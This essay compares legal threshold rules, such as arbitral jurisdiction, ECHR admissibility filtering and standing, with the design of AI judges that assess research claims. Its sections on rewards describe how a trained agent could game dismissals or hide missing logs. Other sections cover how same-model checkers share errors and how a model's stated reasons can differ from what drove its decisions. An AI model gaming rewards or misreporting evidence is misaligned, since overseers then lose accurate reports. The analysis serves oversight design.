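Arbitrators often have to rule on their own jurisdiction. In *First Options of Chicago, Inc. v. Kaplan* (1995), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a firm that cleared stock trades wanted Manuel Kaplan and his wife to pay the debts of Kaplan's investment company. The company had signed an agreement with an arbitration clause, but the couple had not signed it personally. The couple filed a written objection with the arbitrators, who decided that they had jurisdiction over the couple and then ruled for the firm.

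The Supreme Court separated three disagreements: whether the Kaplans owed the money, whether they had agreed to let arbitrators decide that, and who should decide whether they had agreed. It held that a court should decide independently whether the parties agreed to arbitrate, unless there is clear and unmistakable evidence that they left that question to the arbitrators. People who sign contracts seldom think about who will set the limits of an arbitrator's power, so their silence is poor evidence that they agreed to let the arbitrator do it. The Kaplans kept their right to an independent court decision even though they had argued the point before the arbitrators, and they won.

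The protection is weaker in practice than it sounds. Many contracts adopt arbitration rules that let arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction, and many federal appeals courts accept the adoption of those rules as clear enough evidence.

An arbitrator paid to hear cases has a financial reason to find that she has jurisdiction. Training may have a similar effect on an AI judge, since many models rarely decline to answer. Its opinion that it is competent to rule is therefore weak evidence that it is.

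A program should settle every check it can, such as whether the claim comes with three training runs. For the other checks, the operator can use the judge itself, a separate screening model or a person. Using the judge is cheap, but a judge that misunderstands a question may not detect its mistake. A person can give a more independent view, but spending ten minutes on each of a thousand claims would take 167 hours. A screening model costs much less than a person, but it helps only if its mistakes differ from the judge's.

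Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, found signs that a checker built from the same model as the system it checks misses some kinds of mistake. A small model read 120 commercial contracts and reported which of 41 clause types each contained and what those clauses said. Further agents using the same model then challenged, defended and verified the findings. This cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but real clauses reported with the wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli think this happened because the agents shared assumptions, for instance about how large a liability cap usually is. They did not try a different model as the checker, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

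If they are right, a copy of the AI judge could still notice that a log is missing but would probably misread a log the same way the judge does. The laboratory could let the judge decide that a claim is outside its scope, since that does little harm, but not that a claim is within it. The program, a different model or a person would decide that instead. Following *First Options*, whoever decides should do so without seeing the judge's own answer.

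### Checks that are stricter in one direction

The same system had different rules for adding and removing findings. To add a clause that the first reading had missed, the agents had to agree in debate and a verifier had to find the clause in the contract. Deleting one was easier, since the system blocked a deletion only if the verifier had found the clause. Yadav and Gurugubelli chose these rules because their earlier tests suggested that invented clauses were a bigger problem than missed ones.

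The share of absent clauses that the system invented fell from 15.4% to 8.4%. The share of real clauses that it missed also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so omissions did not rise under the stricter rule for additions. However, these figures come from a single run with one model, and the whole debate procedure was new, so the result does not show how much the unequal rules contributed.

The earlier tests also show why an operator needs to know which errors a model tends to make before deciding which way to bias a check. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they correctly detected, according to the AI model that graded them. But GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that were not in the contract, while Qwen3-32B tended to leave conditions out. A reviewer can see and strike an added condition but may never notice a missing one.

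Saying nothing can also be a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B invented the fewest clauses and was the most accurate at detecting whether a clause was present, but it missed 53% of the clauses that set a number, such as a cap on liability.

A laboratory could apply a similar tilt to dismissals. One screener's objection could be enough to return a claim for repair, while a final dismissal would require two screeners to agree. If the screeners had the same error rates as before and made mistakes independently, they would agree to dismiss 0.9² = 81% of defective claims and 0.05² = 0.25% of sound ones. If 2% of 1,000 claims are defective, that means about 16 correct dismissals and two wrong ones, instead of 18 and 49 with one screener. Two copies of one model would do worse because they would share many of their mistakes.

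### A court that turns away most applications

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against 46 countries and disposes of most of them without a judgment. According to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), the court decided 38,573 applications in 2025. It declared 31,562 (82%) inadmissible or struck them off its list, and delivered judgments on the other 7,011. Not all of the 82% were failures for the applicant, because about 1,250 of the applications struck off ended in a settlement or a formal declaration by the government. Staff disposed of another 8,300 applications before they reached a judge, 93% of them because they did not meet the formal requirements.

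The proportion has since risen. The European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) shows that 23,207 of the 26,894 applications decided in the first ten months of 2026 (86%) were inadmissible or struck out. New applications rose 22% from the same period of 2025, and the backlog grew from 53,450 to 59,800.

Judges sitting alone decided 27,488 of the applications in 2025. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*, the president, Mattias Guyomar, explained that the court's staff prepare a proposal and the judge decides whether to follow it. The judge never comes from the country the complaint is about, and can refer a case to a larger panel. If the judge rejects the application, the decision is final and the applicant receives only a letter.

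The moderator raised with Guyomar the criticism that these letters lack detailed reasons. He replied that they contain standardised reasons and sometimes more detail, and that the court has to balance efficiency against transparency. The court introduced the procedure in 2010 to deal with a huge backlog, and in 2015 its member states asked for fuller reasons. Longer letters would take time away from cases that need a full hearing, which is a serious concern for a court with tens of thousands of applications. But a standard reason makes it hard for an applicant to tell whether the judge misunderstood the complaint.

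The admissibility check also covers the merits, because a single judge can declare a complaint inadmissible for being "manifestly ill-founded" as well as for being late or outside the court's jurisdiction. *Bell* allows something similar for frivolous claims, but how often a court uses such a power depends on how weak a claim has to be before a judge considers it obviously weak.

Applications that reach judgment usually succeed. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*, 816 of the 914 judgments in 2025 (many covering several applications) found a violation. This suggests that few weak cases get through, but it doesn't show that the court rejects few strong ones, and the statistics include no error rate for rejections. If 1% of the 28,589 inadmissibility decisions in 2025 were wrong, the court rejected about 286 valid applications.

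### Reasons, refiling and review

An AI system can write a detailed letter for a few cents, so Guyomar's trade-off is much less of a constraint. But a language model can also write a convincing reason that played no part in its decision. The record of a dismissal should therefore state facts that anyone can verify: which check the claim failed, which file or sentence caused the failure, which version of the model ran the check, whether anyone examined the merits, and what would repair the defect. "The log for the third run is missing" is more useful than "Insufficient evidence" because the team knows which file is at issue and can send it or show that it was already there.

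The team should be able to refile unless the laboratory has ruled on the merits. An agent might resubmit the same claim until it passes a check by mistake. To prevent this, the operator can require each new filing to fix the stated defect or identify an error in the dismissal. A deadline can still prevent refiling. The Strasbourg court lets applicants correct an incomplete form, but its registrar, Marialena Tsirli, warned that those who file at the last moment will probably miss the four-month limit before they can do so. An operator can avoid this by pausing the deadline while a team fixes its claim.

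Some wrongly dismissed claimants will never complain, so the laboratory also needs to review a random sample of dismissals. It should give each sampled claim the full merits procedure and mix these claims with ordinary ones, so that the engineers do not know which claims a check rejected.

A small sample is enough to expose a very bad check. In the example with 18 right and 49 wrong dismissals, the chance that five randomly chosen dismissals are all right is C(18, 5)/C(67, 5), or about 0.1%. Five reruns would cost $10,000. Showing that a check is good takes a much larger sample. If a panel in Strasbourg re-examined 299 randomly chosen rejections and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%. Those 299 rejections would be about one in every 92 single-judge decisions from 2025.

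## Where the legal comparison breaks down

The Strasbourg court turns applications away partly so that it can keep functioning, an aim separate from deciding each one correctly. Many threshold rules serve similar aims, which may not apply to an AI judge. Courts and AI judges also differ in the resources a ruling takes, how the participants learn and who checks whose work.

### Rules that protect the court

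As US courts explain it, standing mainly keeps judges out of decisions that belong to elected officials. In *Foreword: The Passive Virtues* (Bickel, 1961), the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel defended a more political use of threshold rules. If the Supreme Court strikes down a law, unelected judges overrule elected representatives, but if it upholds the law, people may take the ruling as an endorsement. Standing, ripeness and the power to refuse an appeal let the Court avoid doing either. According to vLex's *Bickel, Alexander M. (1925–1974)*, he saw avoiding a constitutional question as one way for the Court to accommodate democracy while still enforcing principles.

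*Poe v. Ullman* (1961) shows how this can work. Several patients and their doctor challenged Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, and the Court dismissed the case because the state had hardly ever prosecuted anyone. Four years later, after Connecticut had convicted two people who ran a birth control clinic, the Court struck the ban down. The constitutional question was the same in both cases, but by then there had been a real prosecution, and the public had had more time to argue about the law.

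The law professor Gerald Gunther replied to Bickel in 1964 that a court with jurisdiction has a duty to decide and damages the law if it invents technical reasons for a political choice. He described Bickel's position as "100 per cent insistence on principle, 20 per cent of the time", and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the criticism fair.

Gunther's objection applies even more strongly to an AI judge. Suppose a laboratory's judge returns "not ready for a ruling" whenever a verdict would embarrass a senior researcher. Teams could no longer infer from the label that evidence is missing, and some would waste money on experiments that could not change the outcome. An operator who wants to withhold awkward rulings should use a separate label for them.

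Part of Bickel's argument still applies to AI judges. If an AI judge examines a training method and reports no fault, readers may take that as approval, just as they may when a court upholds a law. This is a reason to let the judge withhold a verdict even when it could produce one.

### Cheap rulings, expensive answers

Bickel's essay opens with the Supreme Court's growing volume of business. Threshold checks save judges' time, but AI rulings are cheap. If a ruling costs ten cents, the laboratory can have 1,000 claims judged for $100, while rerunning the experiments to find out whether those rulings are right would cost $2 million. A check meant to save work should therefore usually come before the engineer reruns an experiment, and it matters much less whether it comes before the AI judge rules.

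Because rulings take little compute, the laboratory can also have the AI judge write a verdict on every claim it dismisses, which *Steel Co.* forbids courts to do. The laboratory can keep those verdicts private and use them to look for wrong dismissals. If the judge would confidently have approved 40 of 300 dismissed claims, the engineers could review those 40 first. They would still need to review a random sample of the rest, because the judge may be wrong about the claims it is unqualified to decide.

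In defence of the legal comparison, the scarcity has largely moved to the engineers rather than disappeared, and a check for missing logs is as useful as before. Limits that only save the AI judge reading, such as a cap on pages, are the hardest to justify. A page cap needs another justification, for example that long arguments mislead the judge.

### When a dismissal is a reward

Developers can use an AI judge's verdicts as rewards, so that training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a win. They then have to decide what reward to give for a dismissal, and that choice affects what the agent learns.

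Suppose a research agent gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and *d* for a dismissal. It has a strong claim with an 80% chance of winning and a weak one with a 30% chance. A ruling on the strong claim is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a ruling on the weak one is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The agent can get a claim dismissed at any time by leaving out a training log.

| Reward for a dismissal (*d*) | Best choice with the strong claim | Best choice with the weak claim |
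|---|---|---|
| −1 | Seek a ruling | Seek a ruling |
| 0 | Seek a ruling | Provoke a dismissal |
| 0.7 | Provoke a dismissal | Provoke a dismissal |

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a dismissal *d*, an agent does better on average by provoking a dismissal when its chance of winning is below (1 + *d*)/2. Setting *d* to −1 removes this incentive but gives agents a reason to hide missing evidence. Suppose the logs for an experiment no longer exist. An agent that admits this has its case dismissed and gets −1, while an agent that hides it and has a 5% chance of winning gets −0.9 on average, so training would favour hiding it.

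An agent with a worse-than-average claim gains from a dismissal even if dismissed claims are left out of the training data. Many training methods compare each reward with the average reward, so omitting a claim has about the same effect as giving it the average reward.

When one debater's gain is the other's loss, no value *d* for a dismissal can make both prefer a ruling. If a ruling is worth *v* to one debater and a dismissal is worth *d*, these are worth −*v* and −*d* to the other. Unless *v* equals *d*, one debater is better off with a dismissal.

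*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) dealt with a similar problem. Its human judges lost points for every extra round, which encouraged them to stop once another round would add little. The debaters had no such penalty. If they had, a debater who expected to lose could have scored better by losing sooner, perhaps by making a worse argument.

Scoring can also discourage an AI judge from declining to rule. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided together whether the supplied evidence supported a claim, and every abstention counted as an error. Ji then used an automatic procedure to rewrite the prompts, and the best version raised the number of correct answers on 120 new claims from 64 to 71. All seven extra correct answers came from claims on which the panel had previously abstained. One change told an agent to answer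 "not supported" instead of abstaining when support was missing. That suited this test, which labelled such claims as unsupported. If an operator wants missing evidence to produce no verdict, the same scoring would encourage the judge to rule when it should abstain.

Courts face a milder version of this problem, because a plaintiff who expects to lose may want to drop the case and sue again in a more favorable court. Federal Rule 41 generally lets her do this once, early in the case, but a second notice dropping the same claim counts as a loss on the merits. A dismissal for disobeying a court order usually counts as a loss too. The laboratory could likewise make the reward depend on the reason for the dismissal. An agent might get −1 if it withheld a log that the server had recorded, and 0 if it correctly reported that no log existed.

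A litigant tries to exploit threshold rules a few times, while an agent may make millions of attempts during training and find loopholes that nobody anticipated. The operator should therefore track the share of claims the AI judge dismisses throughout training. If it rises while the mix of claims stays the same, the agent may have learned to provoke dismissals.

### Screeners that share the judge's mistakes

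In an American trial, the judge screens the evidence, a jury decides the facts, and other judges hear any appeal. An operator may give all these jobs to one model.

Ji's panel shows that copies of a model can make many of the same mistakes. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a domain expert. They read the same evidence, argued for two rounds and usually decided by majority. Ji measured the correlation between each pair of agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Across six datasets, it was 0.86 for the advocate and the expert and 0.52 for the sceptic and the advocate. Rewriting the prompts did not remove the shared errors. Of the 120 new claims, the panel got the same 49 wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives, and 40 of those were claims it rejected even though the evidence supported them.

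Correlated errors undermine the rule that two screeners must agree before a final dismissal. If each wrongly dismisses a share *e* of sound claims and their errors have correlation φ, the share that both wrongly dismiss is

*e*² + φ*e*(1 − *e*)

In the earlier example, where *e* was 5%, a second screener with unrelated errors cut the wrong dismissals from 49 to about two. If the screeners' errors had a correlation of 0.52, about 27 would remain. At 0.86, about 42 would remain, so the second screener would add little. These figures are only illustrative, because Ji measured all errors together rather than wrong dismissals alone.

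The study does not show whether the debate itself helped. The panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 percentage points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it, but the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. On the dataset where the panel gained the most, a single reasoning model was 1.3 points more accurate than the panel.

Human judges are not fully independent either, since they study the same precedents and often attend similar law schools. Giving AI judges different roles can also create some diversity. On one set of Wikipedia claims, the correlation between the sceptic and the advocate was only 0.29. An operator can measure this correlation on settled claims before paying for a second screener, whereas courts seldom have known correct answers to check against. Ji suggests using different models or giving each agent different evidence, but tested neither.

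### Rules that human judges bend

Judges often soften threshold rules in practice. American courts, for example, generously interpret complaints from people without lawyers. If AI judges apply these rules more literally, a rule that works well in court may work badly for them.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 31 federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from a war crimes conviction. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction. Law professors predicted that the earlier ruling would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic.

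In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times, with summaries in place of the longest documents. GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Its decisions were closer to those of law students in a similar experiment than to the judges'. The same was true in 12 of 14 repeat tests with other models or settings, although a sympathetic defendant did affect the decisions of some newer models that read the full documents.

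The other experiment used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and the judge had to choose which law applied. Some judges were given a Wyoming rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. Others were given a looser South Dakota standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. The 61 federal judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*, and it chose the expected law in all 200 runs.

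Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the standard rather than the rule. An operator can't assume that every model will apply the written law whatever the consequences, as a formalist judge would.

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures from the expected answers were mistakes. The South Dakota standard arguably allows a judge to choose the place of the accident. The judges also seemed reluctant to limit a badly injured woman's compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, compared with an expected 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which gave them more discretion.

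The experiments are also limited because they cover only two cases, the judges worked quickly and without their clerks, and repeated runs of one model are not like a group of different judges. There is also no agreed way to tell whose decisions were better. Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because otherwise law students would be better judges than professionals. This inference is weak because the professionals may not have been at their best under these conditions. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own rulings.

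*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion about formalism. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Prompting the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

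Other research has found models to be less literal. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested models on short stories in which a rule's wording and its purpose can conflict. For example, if a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers, the wording excludes a guide dog that disturbs no one but allows a squawking parrot. Both wording and purpose affected the models' answers, much as they affected people's, even in stories written after the models' training data ended. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most of five models acting as judges leaned towards broad readings of rules over narrow ones.

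These results are compatible. A rule's purpose helps determine what the rule means, whereas sympathy is a reason to depart from it. A model might therefore admit the guide dog but refuse to excuse a clear violation committed for a good reason. Nunes and colleagues also compared the models with laypeople and asked only whether someone had broken the rule.

Human judges also sometimes refuse to rule on a case. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a trial judge mistakenly gave a prisoner, Keith Bowles, 17 days to appeal instead of the 14 the law allowed. Bowles filed within the 17 days but after the legal deadline, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that his appeal was too late.

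The laboratory could easily create a case like this if it required three training logs per method and its own server lost one of a team's three. A human reviewer might let the team's claim through, but an AI judge that applied the rule literally would dismiss it. The operator should write an exception for losses that are not the team's fault, and let teams take unforeseen cases to a person.

Written exceptions also have an advantage over discretion because people bend rules unevenly. *Man and machine* (2026) cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though courts assigned the cases at random. If the laboratory writes down the exception for lost logs, every team can benefit from it, not just those with a lenient reviewer. Consistent dismissals also make a bad rule easier to notice and correct.

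### Legal systems that filter less

The American rules of evidence are only one design. German civil courts and French criminal courts have few formal rules about which evidence they may hear, which brings them closer to the free proof that Bentham wanted. German law still excludes some material, such as confessions obtained by torture.

German courts have a different safeguard. They must give reasons, which a higher court can often review. An American jury usually gives none, so the judge controls what evidence it hears. The German design seems to suit an AI judge better, because an AI judge can write reasons for every ruling. But in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner warned that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. An operator who admits evidence freely should therefore still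 compare verdicts with and without the doubtful evidence.

In many civil-law countries, judges also do more of the investigating. In these inquisitorial systems, a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence instead of relying on two opposing sides. Michael and colleagues explain that this is hard to copy with AI because the magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth. Developers turn to debate because they do not know how to create that incentive directly.

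An experiment with human judges shows what can go wrong with a single investigator who may be dishonest. The judges answered questions about stories they could not read. In one setting, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In the other, the judge consulted one person who had read it, and who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one consultant. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between the two settings, possibly because it was not yet skilled enough at argument or deception. The comparison is also unfair to magistrates, because the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for and a magistrate is not supposed to be.

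In court, one side may have a better lawyer, more money, or evidence that it keeps hidden until trial. Michael and colleagues point out that AI debate can reduce differences in skill and access to information by using the same model on both sides. But Ji's results suggest that neither copy would correct a mistake that both make.

An operator can still automate part of the magistrate's job. A fixed program can collect every log from the server and compare the training and test images, regardless of which result would help the research agent. This does not require a truth-seeking model, although someone has to choose what the program looks for.

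### Government agencies as a closer match

US government agencies decide huge numbers of claims, such as those for disability benefits, and in some ways they resemble AI judges more than courts do. The constitutional rule on standing does not bind them. Federal law lets them receive almost any evidence at formal hearings, though they must exclude what is irrelevant or needlessly repetitive.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make agency decisions easier to check and contest. Agencies need experts to handle complicated problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to understand. The law has responded by adding procedures, but these have become a burden too. A recent change to one number in an air pollution standard took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

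Caputo proposes that agencies use AI to process large numbers of claims and comments, while courts, Congress and the public use it to search the records and find the assumptions behind a decision. Without hiring an expert, a person whose claim failed might then identify which step to challenge. Each agency would keep a file on its AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and a significant change to the model could require a new public procedure. Under a standard that Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would give an agency credit for properly testing its AI tools. One audit could cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

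Caputo is arguing for a change in the law, and acknowledges that putting it into practice would require testing in each field. An audit also measures how a system performs across many cases. A 98% accuracy rate is little help to someone whose case is in the other 2%, who needs a way to contest the individual decision. And if the agency and its overseers use the same model, they may miss the same mistakes.

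### Which purposes carry over

The table lists the main legal checks and what remains of their purpose when the adjudicator is an AI system.

| Legal check | Main purpose in court | Does the purpose carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-matter jurisdiction | Divide power between courts | No, but an AI judge needs limits based on its measured accuracy |
| Standing | Keep courts out of political decisions | Mostly no, though limits on requests can protect human reviewers and the people affected |
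| Failure to state a claim | Avoid the cost of cases that would fail even if the facts were true | Yes, when reaching the right answer takes expensive work |
| Ripeness | Avoid ruling before the facts are known | Yes, but not as a way to avoid awkward questions |
| Relevance | Keep attention on facts that matter | Yes, with a low bar |
| Exclusion of misleading evidence | Protect jurors from evidence they would overrate | Only for material shown to mislead the particular model |
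| Reliability of expert evidence | Keep out methods that jurors cannot assess | Yes, with validation tests as the usual proof |
| Objections to form | Make questions and claims clear enough to answer | Yes, and in AI debate they can also expose fragile arguments |
| Jurisdiction before the merits | Stop courts from ruling without power | Partly, since an operator can record a private verdict but should not let anyone rely on it |
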